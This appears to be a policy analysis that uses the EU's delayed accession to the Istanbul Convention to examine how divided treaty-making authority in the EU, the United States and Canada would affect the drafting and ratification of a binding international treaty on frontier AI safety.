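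The ruling came on 6 October 2021, but ministers did not act on it for more than 16 months. On 21 February 2023 they voted by qualified majority to seek the European Parliament's consent, according to BNT News' *EU prepares to join Istanbul Convention*. They approved the final decisions on 1 June without a vote, although Agence Europe's *European Union ratifies Istanbul Convention* reported that a handful of countries that had not ratified expressed reservations. The EU deposited its approval on 28 June, and the convention took effect for it on 1 October, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Union deposited the instrument of approval of the Istanbul Convention* (2023).

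The timing of the vote suggests a political cause for the delay. Sweden had taken over the Council's rotating presidency, which sets the agenda, seven weeks earlier. Its predecessors in 2022 were France, which had defended the practice of waiting, and the Czech Republic, which had not ratified the convention. The change of presidency may have mattered more than the Court's opinion, though the opinion gave Sweden firm legal ground.

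Bulgaria fits the lever explanation closely. It argued in Court that the EU would intrude on national powers by joining the convention without all its members. But in a statement in the minutes of the Council of the European Union (2023), it said it voted no because its Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that the convention promotes ideas about "gender" that conflict with the Bulgarian constitution.

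Opposition to the convention's content does not explain every government's objections. The Court listed eight governments whose objections it rejected: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Slovakia and Spain. France, Greece, Ireland and Spain had already ratified the convention, so they did not object to its content. They were defending a general rule that protects their own role in mixed agreements. *The non-ratification of mixed agreements* (Van der Loo and Wessel, 2017) describes that role as a reason governments prefer such agreements. National ratification gives each state a veto and makes it more visible abroad.

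Governments can also favour EU-only agreements for political reasons. Association agreements are traditionally mixed, but the one with Kosovo is EU-only because several member states did not want to recognise Kosovo implicitly by ratifying it themselves.

The opponents could not have held up the Istanbul Convention alone. Six member states had not ratified it by November 2020, according to Agence Europe's *EU can conclude Istanbul Convention without common agreement of all Member States*. They had about 8% of the EU's population, and blocking a qualified majority normally takes at least four states with more than 35%. The other governments could have outvoted them at any time. The practice of waiting for common agreement gave a small minority a veto, and it lasted because governments that supported the convention also valued the practice.

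The delay can be roughly divided into legal and political parts. The EU ratified the AI convention 20 months after signing it, with no open dispute. At that pace, it would have joined the Istanbul Convention in early 2019, about 52 months earlier than it did. The Court's procedure took 27 of those months. That part of the delay was formally legal, although Parliament would have had no question for the Court if ministers had simply voted. The 16 months between the ruling and the Council's vote were political, because no legal doubt remained about whether a majority could act.

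### Twenty-seven approvals

A mixed agreement can also be late simply because so many parliaments have to approve it, even if no government is using the law to gain leverage. If 27 parliaments each have the same independent chance of approving in time, the chance that all of them do is that figure raised to the 27th power. Press reports on the Canadian agreement often counted 38 national and regional assemblies, so the table includes that number too.

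| Chance that each assembly approves in time | All 27 approve | All 38 approve |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 76% | 68% |
| 97.5% | 50% | 38% |
| 95% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 6% | 2% |

A treaty that would pass easily in any one country can therefore be more likely than not to miss its date.

The same effect lengthens the wait even if every parliament eventually approves. Suppose each takes a year on average and is equally likely to finish on any day, however long it has already taken. The average wait for the slowest of 27 is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/27, or about 3.9 years. The fifth approval would arrive after about ten weeks, so a treaty that needs only a set number of ratifications can start much sooner than a mixed agreement with a single partner country.

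Real parliaments do not decide independently, so the table can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It is too pessimistic when the same campaign, recession or court ruling affects many countries at once, because refusals then tend to come together. In an extreme case, a treaty might face a 5% risk of a scandal that would make every parliament reject it, and otherwise every parliament would approve it. Each parliament would then have a 95% chance of approving, and the chance that all 27 approve would also be 95%, compared with 25% in the table.

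Unequal chances of ratification also matter. If 26 parliaments each have a 99.9% chance of ratifying and the last has 50%, the treaty has a 49% chance, and almost all the risk lies in one country. The Canadian agreement looks closer to this case than to one in which every country poses the same risk. HillNotes counted 17 ratifications in August 2025, and the total was the same in September 2026.

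One approval can also depend on another, as when governments waited for Poland over the Doha Amendment. A country can also reconsider a treaty after its parliament has approved it. The Dutch parliament had already approved the EU's association agreement with Ukraine when voters rejected it in an advisory referendum in April 2016. Turnout was 32%, and 61.1% voted against, so about a fifth of the Dutch electorate reopened a treaty that covered the whole EU. The agreement entered into force in September 2017, after EU leaders adopted a decision on how to interpret it.

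The table is too optimistic because it does not account for bargaining. A government that has not yet approved an agreement gains influence as the others finish, because its refusal would hurt them more. It can use that influence for unrelated aims, as Romania and Bulgaria did over Canada's visa requirements.

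## Designing a binding AI safety treaty for divided authority

An agreement that needs approval in all 27 EU member states may be delayed for years by the slowest. The Council of Europe's AI convention avoided that delay, but it does little about the most capable AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the governments in its sample had negotiated or signed the convention, and that none had taken on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so. A binding treaty on frontier AI safety would need new text, so its drafters can still plan for disputes over treaty-making authority, which the published proposals have hardly begun to do.

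### What the published proposals leave out

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles with commentary. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs above 10²² FLOP in writing. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto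 its decisions.

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft for states. None of its articles provides for a regional organisation such as the EU, or for a federal state whose provinces hold some of the power, and MIRI's article-by-article *Summary* (2026) adds nothing on either. Several deadlines run from the treaty's entry into force, including 120 days to move all large chip clusters into monitored facilities, but the draft has no rule for when the treaty enters into force, including how many governments must ratify it or which ones. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters admit they are "not well-versed in international law".

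These gaps would hurt governments with divided authority more than others. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If France had ratified but one regional parliament's debate was still holding up Belgium, Belgian data centres would lose the right to run large clusters, and France would have to keep such chips from a neighbour in the same single market. A party accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself, but the EU needed two weeks to prepare a routine position for a committee on railways. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them, without a vote in any other party's parliament.

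Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would struggle to sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, much as it does for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They propose no similar arrangement for the EU, although every leading chip factory depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

Other proposals are less complete. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of developers above a computing threshold, with the power to order a pause. Its abstract does not list divided authority among the subjects it covers. But this kind of overseer would suit Europe, because the EU's AI Office and France both joined such a network in 2024.

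*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) studies how governments that have already joined such an agreement would relax or leave it. It assumes that NATO's members and China have signed. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO, so this assumption divides the EU.

Governments have offered outlines rather than drafts. On 21 September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Canada and eight EU member states, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories asked "governments and regional organisations" to coordinate standards, but asked only "UN member states" to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The wording is probably accidental, but a founding text that repeated it would exclude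 the EU, which is not a UN member state.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also wanted an institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA. Only states can be full members of those two bodies, whereas the UN's climate convention, which Garekar gives as a model, admits the EU. The choice of model would therefore settle part of the competence question before anyone discussed it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), a diplomatic statement from November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

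The Council of Europe's AI convention would be a poor framework for a treaty that has to include China, although its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. Under Article 31, a state that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, after the convention has entered into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties. Article 3 also excludes national defence.

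This drafting will matter only if the leading AI powers want a treaty. In the version published this July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated that the political will does not yet exist. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

### Four duties, three governments

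Suppose a treaty requires each party to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, admit international inspectors to data centres, control exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, and limit military AI systems. Different levels of government hold the powers needed to carry out these duties.

| Duty | Who holds authority in the EU | Could the EU join alone for this duty? | United States | Canada |
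|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licences | Shared for companies; member states for security agencies | Yes for companies, if the Council agrees | Congress, which has passed no licensing law | Probably Parliament, but untested |
| Data centre inspections | Shared for commercial sites; member states for security sites | Perhaps for commercial sites only | Congress, subject to limits on searches | Parliament and provinces |
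| Chip exports | EU, with licences issued by national authorities | Yes | Federal government | Federal government |
| Military systems | Member states | No | Federal government | Federal government |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require a training licence, and its duties apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market. It excludes research, testing and development before release, models made solely for scientific research, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

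A treaty licence would apply earlier than the Act and at a lower threshold. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need a licence but would fall below the Act's presumption. The Act would also barely affect a company that trained a far larger model and used it only for its own research, although that is the kind of model that worries supporters of a safety treaty.

The Commission could still claim exclusive competence, arguing that EU law already covers the area to a large extent. That argument worked for the AI convention because the convention and the AI Act left out much the same subjects. It would be weaker here, since the treaty would regulate the stage of development that the Act excludes. But the internal market is a shared competence, so an EU-only agreement on commercial training would still be possible without exclusive competence. The EU could also pass its own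 licensing law first and acquire exclusive competence that way, as in ERTA. That might take years, since the AI Act took three from proposal to adoption. Neither route would cover a model trained by a national intelligence agency.

An EU law admitting treaty inspectors to commercial data centres seems possible, because the Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and demand access to them, and its officials search company offices in competition cases. But one building may hold both a start-up's servers and a defence ministry's. Euratom has a similar problem, since its safeguards do not cover nuclear material meant for defence, and in practice someone has to decide which parts of a plant are covered. The Court's reasoning on the Singapore agreement suggests that the member states would have to consent if inspectors could also make rulings against companies without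 review by national courts.

The EU, rather than its member states, has authority over chip exports. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which controls exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), is based on trade policy, an exclusive EU competence. National authorities issue the licences, and Article 9 lets member states add their own controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some of ASML's machines. The Dutch government can therefore restrict ASML's exports through national controls, but it needs EU authorisation to promise other countries that it will.

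MIRI's draft would go further and require 14 days' notice and international approval for every transfer of AI chips, including domestic ones. Most dual-use goods move freely between EU countries, so this rule would change the single market as well as trade policy.

**Military systems.** The EU can make agreements on foreign and security policy if its governments are unanimous, but each member state keeps control of its own national security and armed forces.

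The military duties would prevent the EU from joining the whole treaty alone, and the export duties would prevent the member states from joining without the EU, or at least its authorisation. The treaty would be a mandatory mixed agreement, even though only one of its four duties lies wholly outside EU competence.

The United States could accept all four duties as one party. The obstacle would be Congress, which has the power to license training but has not used it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry. That law requires a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry, and lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security. MIRI's draft gives inspectors access within 24 hours, so Congress would probably have to arrange for warrants in advance. Washington could not order state officials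 to help, but federal inspectors would not need them.

Canada's federal government controls exports and the armed forces, but its power to license AI training is less certain. It based an AI bill on its power over interprovincial and international trade, but the bill died in January 2025 before any court could consider it. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a federal takeover of securities regulation because day-to-day supervision of an industry belongs to the provinces. It added that managing risks to the whole financial system could be a federal matter. By analogy, a law aimed at catastrophic risk from a few very large training runs would be more likely to be upheld than one that supervised AI companies generally.

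Provinces also control the land and much of the electricity that data centres need. Canada's Parliament could avoid that dispute by declaring large data centres to be works "for the general advantage of Canada", which would bring them under federal law. Parliament did this for nuclear facilities. Provinces would resent the declaration, and Ottawa would have to decide whether inspections were worth the conflict.

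### Letting the EU join

A regional organisation clause would allow the EU to become a party. If the treaty admitted only states, the EU could still authorise its members to join, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty. With an AI safety treaty, however, governments would dispute which parts fell under the EU's authority.

Treaties with a clause that lets an organisation such as the EU join alongside its members usually ask for a declaration of competence. In it, the organisation lists the subjects its members have transferred to it, so that the other parties know who is responsible for each obligation. A precise list goes out of date whenever the EU passes a law in the field, and writing it may start the dispute over authority that the clause was meant to avoid. A vague list, like the EU's under the Paris Agreement, is of little use to the other parties.

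Under the UN's Law of the Sea Convention, any party may ask the EU and its members who is responsible for a specific matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, each is liable for the whole. An AI treaty could copy this rule but set a fixed deadline, such as ten days. The EU could then join before settling its internal division of powers, and a government whose inspectors had been turned away from a data centre would know whom to hold responsible. But a member state might have to answer for the Commission's failure, or the Commission for a member state's. Some EU governments would resist, since they gave fear of this kind of liability as one reason for waiting to ratify the Istanbul Convention together.

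The treaty should also specify how many votes the EU has. The AI convention does not, so the EU's request for 27 votes remains unresolved. Other parties can fairly object that an organisation that joins without its member states should not outvote twenty countries. The EU can reply that its members would have 27 votes if they joined separately. But separate states sometimes disagree, whereas the EU casts all its votes the same way.

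One compromise would be to adapt the voting rule in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. When its parties cannot agree on tighter limits for a chemical, they can adopt them by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could require two majorities, one of votes and one of parties, with the EU counted as a single party. If 20 other countries joined, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes but would be only one of 21 parties, so it would need ten allies to pass anything. The drawback is that the other 20 could pass nothing without the EU. They might accept that more readily in a treaty on chips, where the EU matters, than in one on human rights.

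MIRI's draft avoids this problem because only the Executive Council votes. European governments would probably find that harder to accept than other governments find the EU having 27 votes.

### Federal clauses

Article 33 of the AI convention, its federal clause, lets a federal state reserve the right to take on obligations only so far as they fit the basic principles that divide power between its central government and its states or provinces. The convention must still apply to the central government. Where a duty falls to states or provinces that the federation cannot require to legislate, the federal government must tell them about it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. Article 34 allows this reservation at signature or ratification and permits no others. The EU is not a federal state, so it cannot use Article 33.

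The clause lets a federation ratify without first persuading every province, which would have spared Canada some of its trouble with Kyoto. The objection is that it creates unequal duties. Switzerland or Canada could accept fewer duties than Norway and still have the same vote, and Article 33 does not require a federal state to list the duties it leaves to its provinces. Companies might also move to whichever province had not acted.

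This objection is strongest against a loosely written clause, and Article 33 is looser than the almost identical clause in the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. The cybercrime convention has an extra paragraph that forbids a federal state from using the reservation to "exclude or substantially diminish" its duties. The United States ratified that convention in 2006 with a federal reservation. An AI safety treaty could include the same paragraph, and require a federal state to name the affected articles and report each year on what its provinces have done.

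They could also confine the clause to secondary duties. Licensing very large training runs, controlling chip exports and limiting military systems are all federal matters in the United States and mostly federal in Canada, so neither country would need an exemption for them. The 1966 covenant on civil and political rights has no federal clause and applies to all parts of federal states. Canada joined it after consulting the provinces, so a treaty without such a clause can work, though it may take longer to ratify.

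American states might fear that a treaty would override their own AI laws. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, the states have an opening, if not a moral duty, to protect their residents. A safety treaty could address the states' fear by setting only minimum standards. Article 22 of the AI convention already lets each party give wider protection than the convention requires. Congress could still override state laws, but the treaty would not give it a new reason to do so.

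### Keeping EU rules between EU members

Article 27(2) of the AI convention is a disconnection clause. Parties that are EU members must apply EU rules to one another in the areas the convention covers, "without prejudice to the object and purpose of this Convention", and must apply the convention fully with other parties. Without such a clause, two EU members might have to choose between the convention and EU law.

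The clause currently applies to no EU member state, since none is a party to the convention. Its last sentence extends the same rule to other parties bound by EU rules, so it would apply to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein if they ratified the convention and adopted the AI Act through their agreement with the EU.

In a safety treaty, the clause would be most useful for chips. A shipment from a Dutch warehouse to a German data centre could stay under single-market rules, provided the EU kept a central register and shared it with the treaty's inspectors. The clause would be dangerous if it covered inspections, because European officials would then inspect European data centres under European rules, and China or the United States would have to trust the results. The Soviet Union refused to trust Euratom in this way during the 1960s. Other governments might also demand exemptions for their own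 blocs. Limiting the clause to named articles on transfers within the single market would be less convenient for the EU but easier to defend.

### Starting before everyone has ratified

A treaty's ratification threshold determines how much one slow government can delay it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The AI convention's threshold is much lower, but it became harder to reach once the EU decided to join without its member states joining separately.

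A treaty on frontier AI could enter into force once a few named essential states, such as the United States and China, and a modest number of others have ratified it. This threshold should count the EU's ratification without requiring its member states to ratify. If the threshold used shares of the world's AI computing power, as the Paris Agreement used shares of emissions, the treaty would have to state whether the EU's ratification counts the computing power located in its member states. In 2016, observers were unsure whether the EU's ratification of the Paris Agreement would count its member states' emissions.

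A low threshold also has a drawback, because early parties would accept limits on their companies that competitors in other countries did not face. The treaty could reduce this disadvantage by starting its institutions and reporting duties at the low threshold but delaying its limits on training until the named states had joined.

Provisional application is another way to start a treaty early, as it was for Canada's tariffs. It suits an AI safety treaty less well, because a government can usually end it on short notice, and by then other parties might have given up computing power they could not quickly rebuild. The wording of a provisional application clause can also cause disputes. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 applied provisionally to each signatory to the extent its own laws allowed. Russia never ratified the treaty. After tribunals awarded the former shareholders of the oil company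 Yukos more than $50 billion in 2014, Russia spent over a decade contesting whether provisional application had bound it.

The drafters could avoid that argument by listing the articles that apply provisionally. Chip registers, incident reports and the hiring of inspectors would be sensible choices. Similarly, a preparatory commission for the nuclear test ban has run hundreds of monitoring stations since the late 1990s, although on-site inspections must wait for the treaty to enter into force. A verification body can therefore gather evidence and expertise for decades without a treaty in force, but the commission's work may also have made some governments content to leave the test ban unratified.

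A rule for signatories would also help if the treaty followed MIRI's proposal to deny AI chips to non-parties. A government that had signed, accepted inspections and started its approval procedure could keep its access to chips for two or three years. This would reduce the pressure to ratify quickly, but a regional parliament could no longer cut a whole country off from AI hardware just by delaying its approval.

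### Splitting the treaty and settling the mandate

In the worked example, the member states have to join the whole treaty mainly because of its military duties. The drafters could move these duties to a separate protocol for states and keep licences, commercial inspections and chip exports in a main treaty that the EU might join without its member states. Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of their proposal, and point out that nuclear arms control developed through several treaties.

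Splitting a trade agreement did its supporters little harm because tariffs work without investor tribunals, but splitting a safety treaty could leave a serious gap. If a defence ministry may train a model that a company may not, a developer has a reason to move its largest training run into a military programme, and the treaty's limit on training would then have little effect. A better division would keep one short article in the main treaty banning runs above the highest threshold for everyone, including governments. The EU's member states would have to join for that article, but their parliaments might approve it faster because it would be a single sentence. The detailed rules on licences and inspections could go into a protocol that the EU could join on its own. To prevent governments from accepting only the easier part, the protocol could admit only parties that had also accepted the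 ban.

The EU's mandate should allow either an EU-only or a mixed agreement. The Council's early commitment to a mixed agreement gave opponents of the Mercosur split a legal argument, and its mandate for the AI convention did not identify the subjects it covered. A mandate for a safety treaty could cover every subject on which the EU has some power, put national officials in the same delegation for security matters, and leave that choice open until the text is final. Governments would give up leverage by agreeing to this, and the delegation would need more time to respond in negotiations.

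The EU could also ask the Court of Justice about competence at the start. In 1996 the Court accepted such a request about joining the European Convention on Human Rights before negotiations had begun, because the purpose of the agreement was already known. It refused to judge whether the agreement was compatible with EU law, because the agreement had no content yet. Recent opinions have taken about as long as the negotiations on the AI convention did, so an early request might produce an answer by the time the text was ready. The risk is that negotiators later change the outline on which the Court ruled.

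Other governments could prepare in similar ways. Congress could pass a licensing and reporting law before the Senate considered a treaty, as it did with refrigerant gases. Canada's federal government could seek the provinces' written support before signing.

### When slow approval is worth having

Most of these tools reduce the number of parliaments that can delay a treaty. Some people would object to that, because limits on AI training would affect jobs, research and national defence, and foreign inspectors would enter private buildings. Voters who had no say might later support a party that promised to withdraw, and a treaty approved by many parliaments may be harder to abandon than one that a president joined alone. Wallonia's refusal in 2016 also won a hearing for objections that the Commission had neglected.

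Part of the reply is that AI can change faster than governments ratify treaties. Finke assumes that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and that a country could build a frontier data centre in as little as four months. If a treaty took four years to enter into force, governments would have set its thresholds for models that were by then several generations out of date. Such a delay does not make consent better informed, and the last parliament to approve may be voting on a treaty that no longer fits the technology.

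A unanimity rule lets one national parliament block a treaty that 26 others have approved, even though those parliaments also represent their voters. National parliaments can influence an EU-only treaty without ratifying it. Denmark's, for example, gives its ministers a mandate before they vote in the Council. The European Parliament would also have to consent to a treaty on licences or chips.

Still, a treaty that limits a whole industry and raises military questions probably needs more approval than the law requires. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Governments could bring such an agreement into force quickly, with a low threshold and provisional rules, and make its renewal depend on full approval by national parliaments. The parliaments would then vote with several years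 of inspections and actual costs to consider.

The period would have to run from entry into force, because the Doha Amendment's limits were fixed to calendar dates and were in force for only one day. Finke warns that developers who expected an agreement to lapse could prepare for a burst of training, and that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal date. If renewal required approval from every parliament, one slow parliament could also cause the limits to lapse. The original agreement would therefore need to stay in force for the parties that had approved renewal while the others finished their approval.
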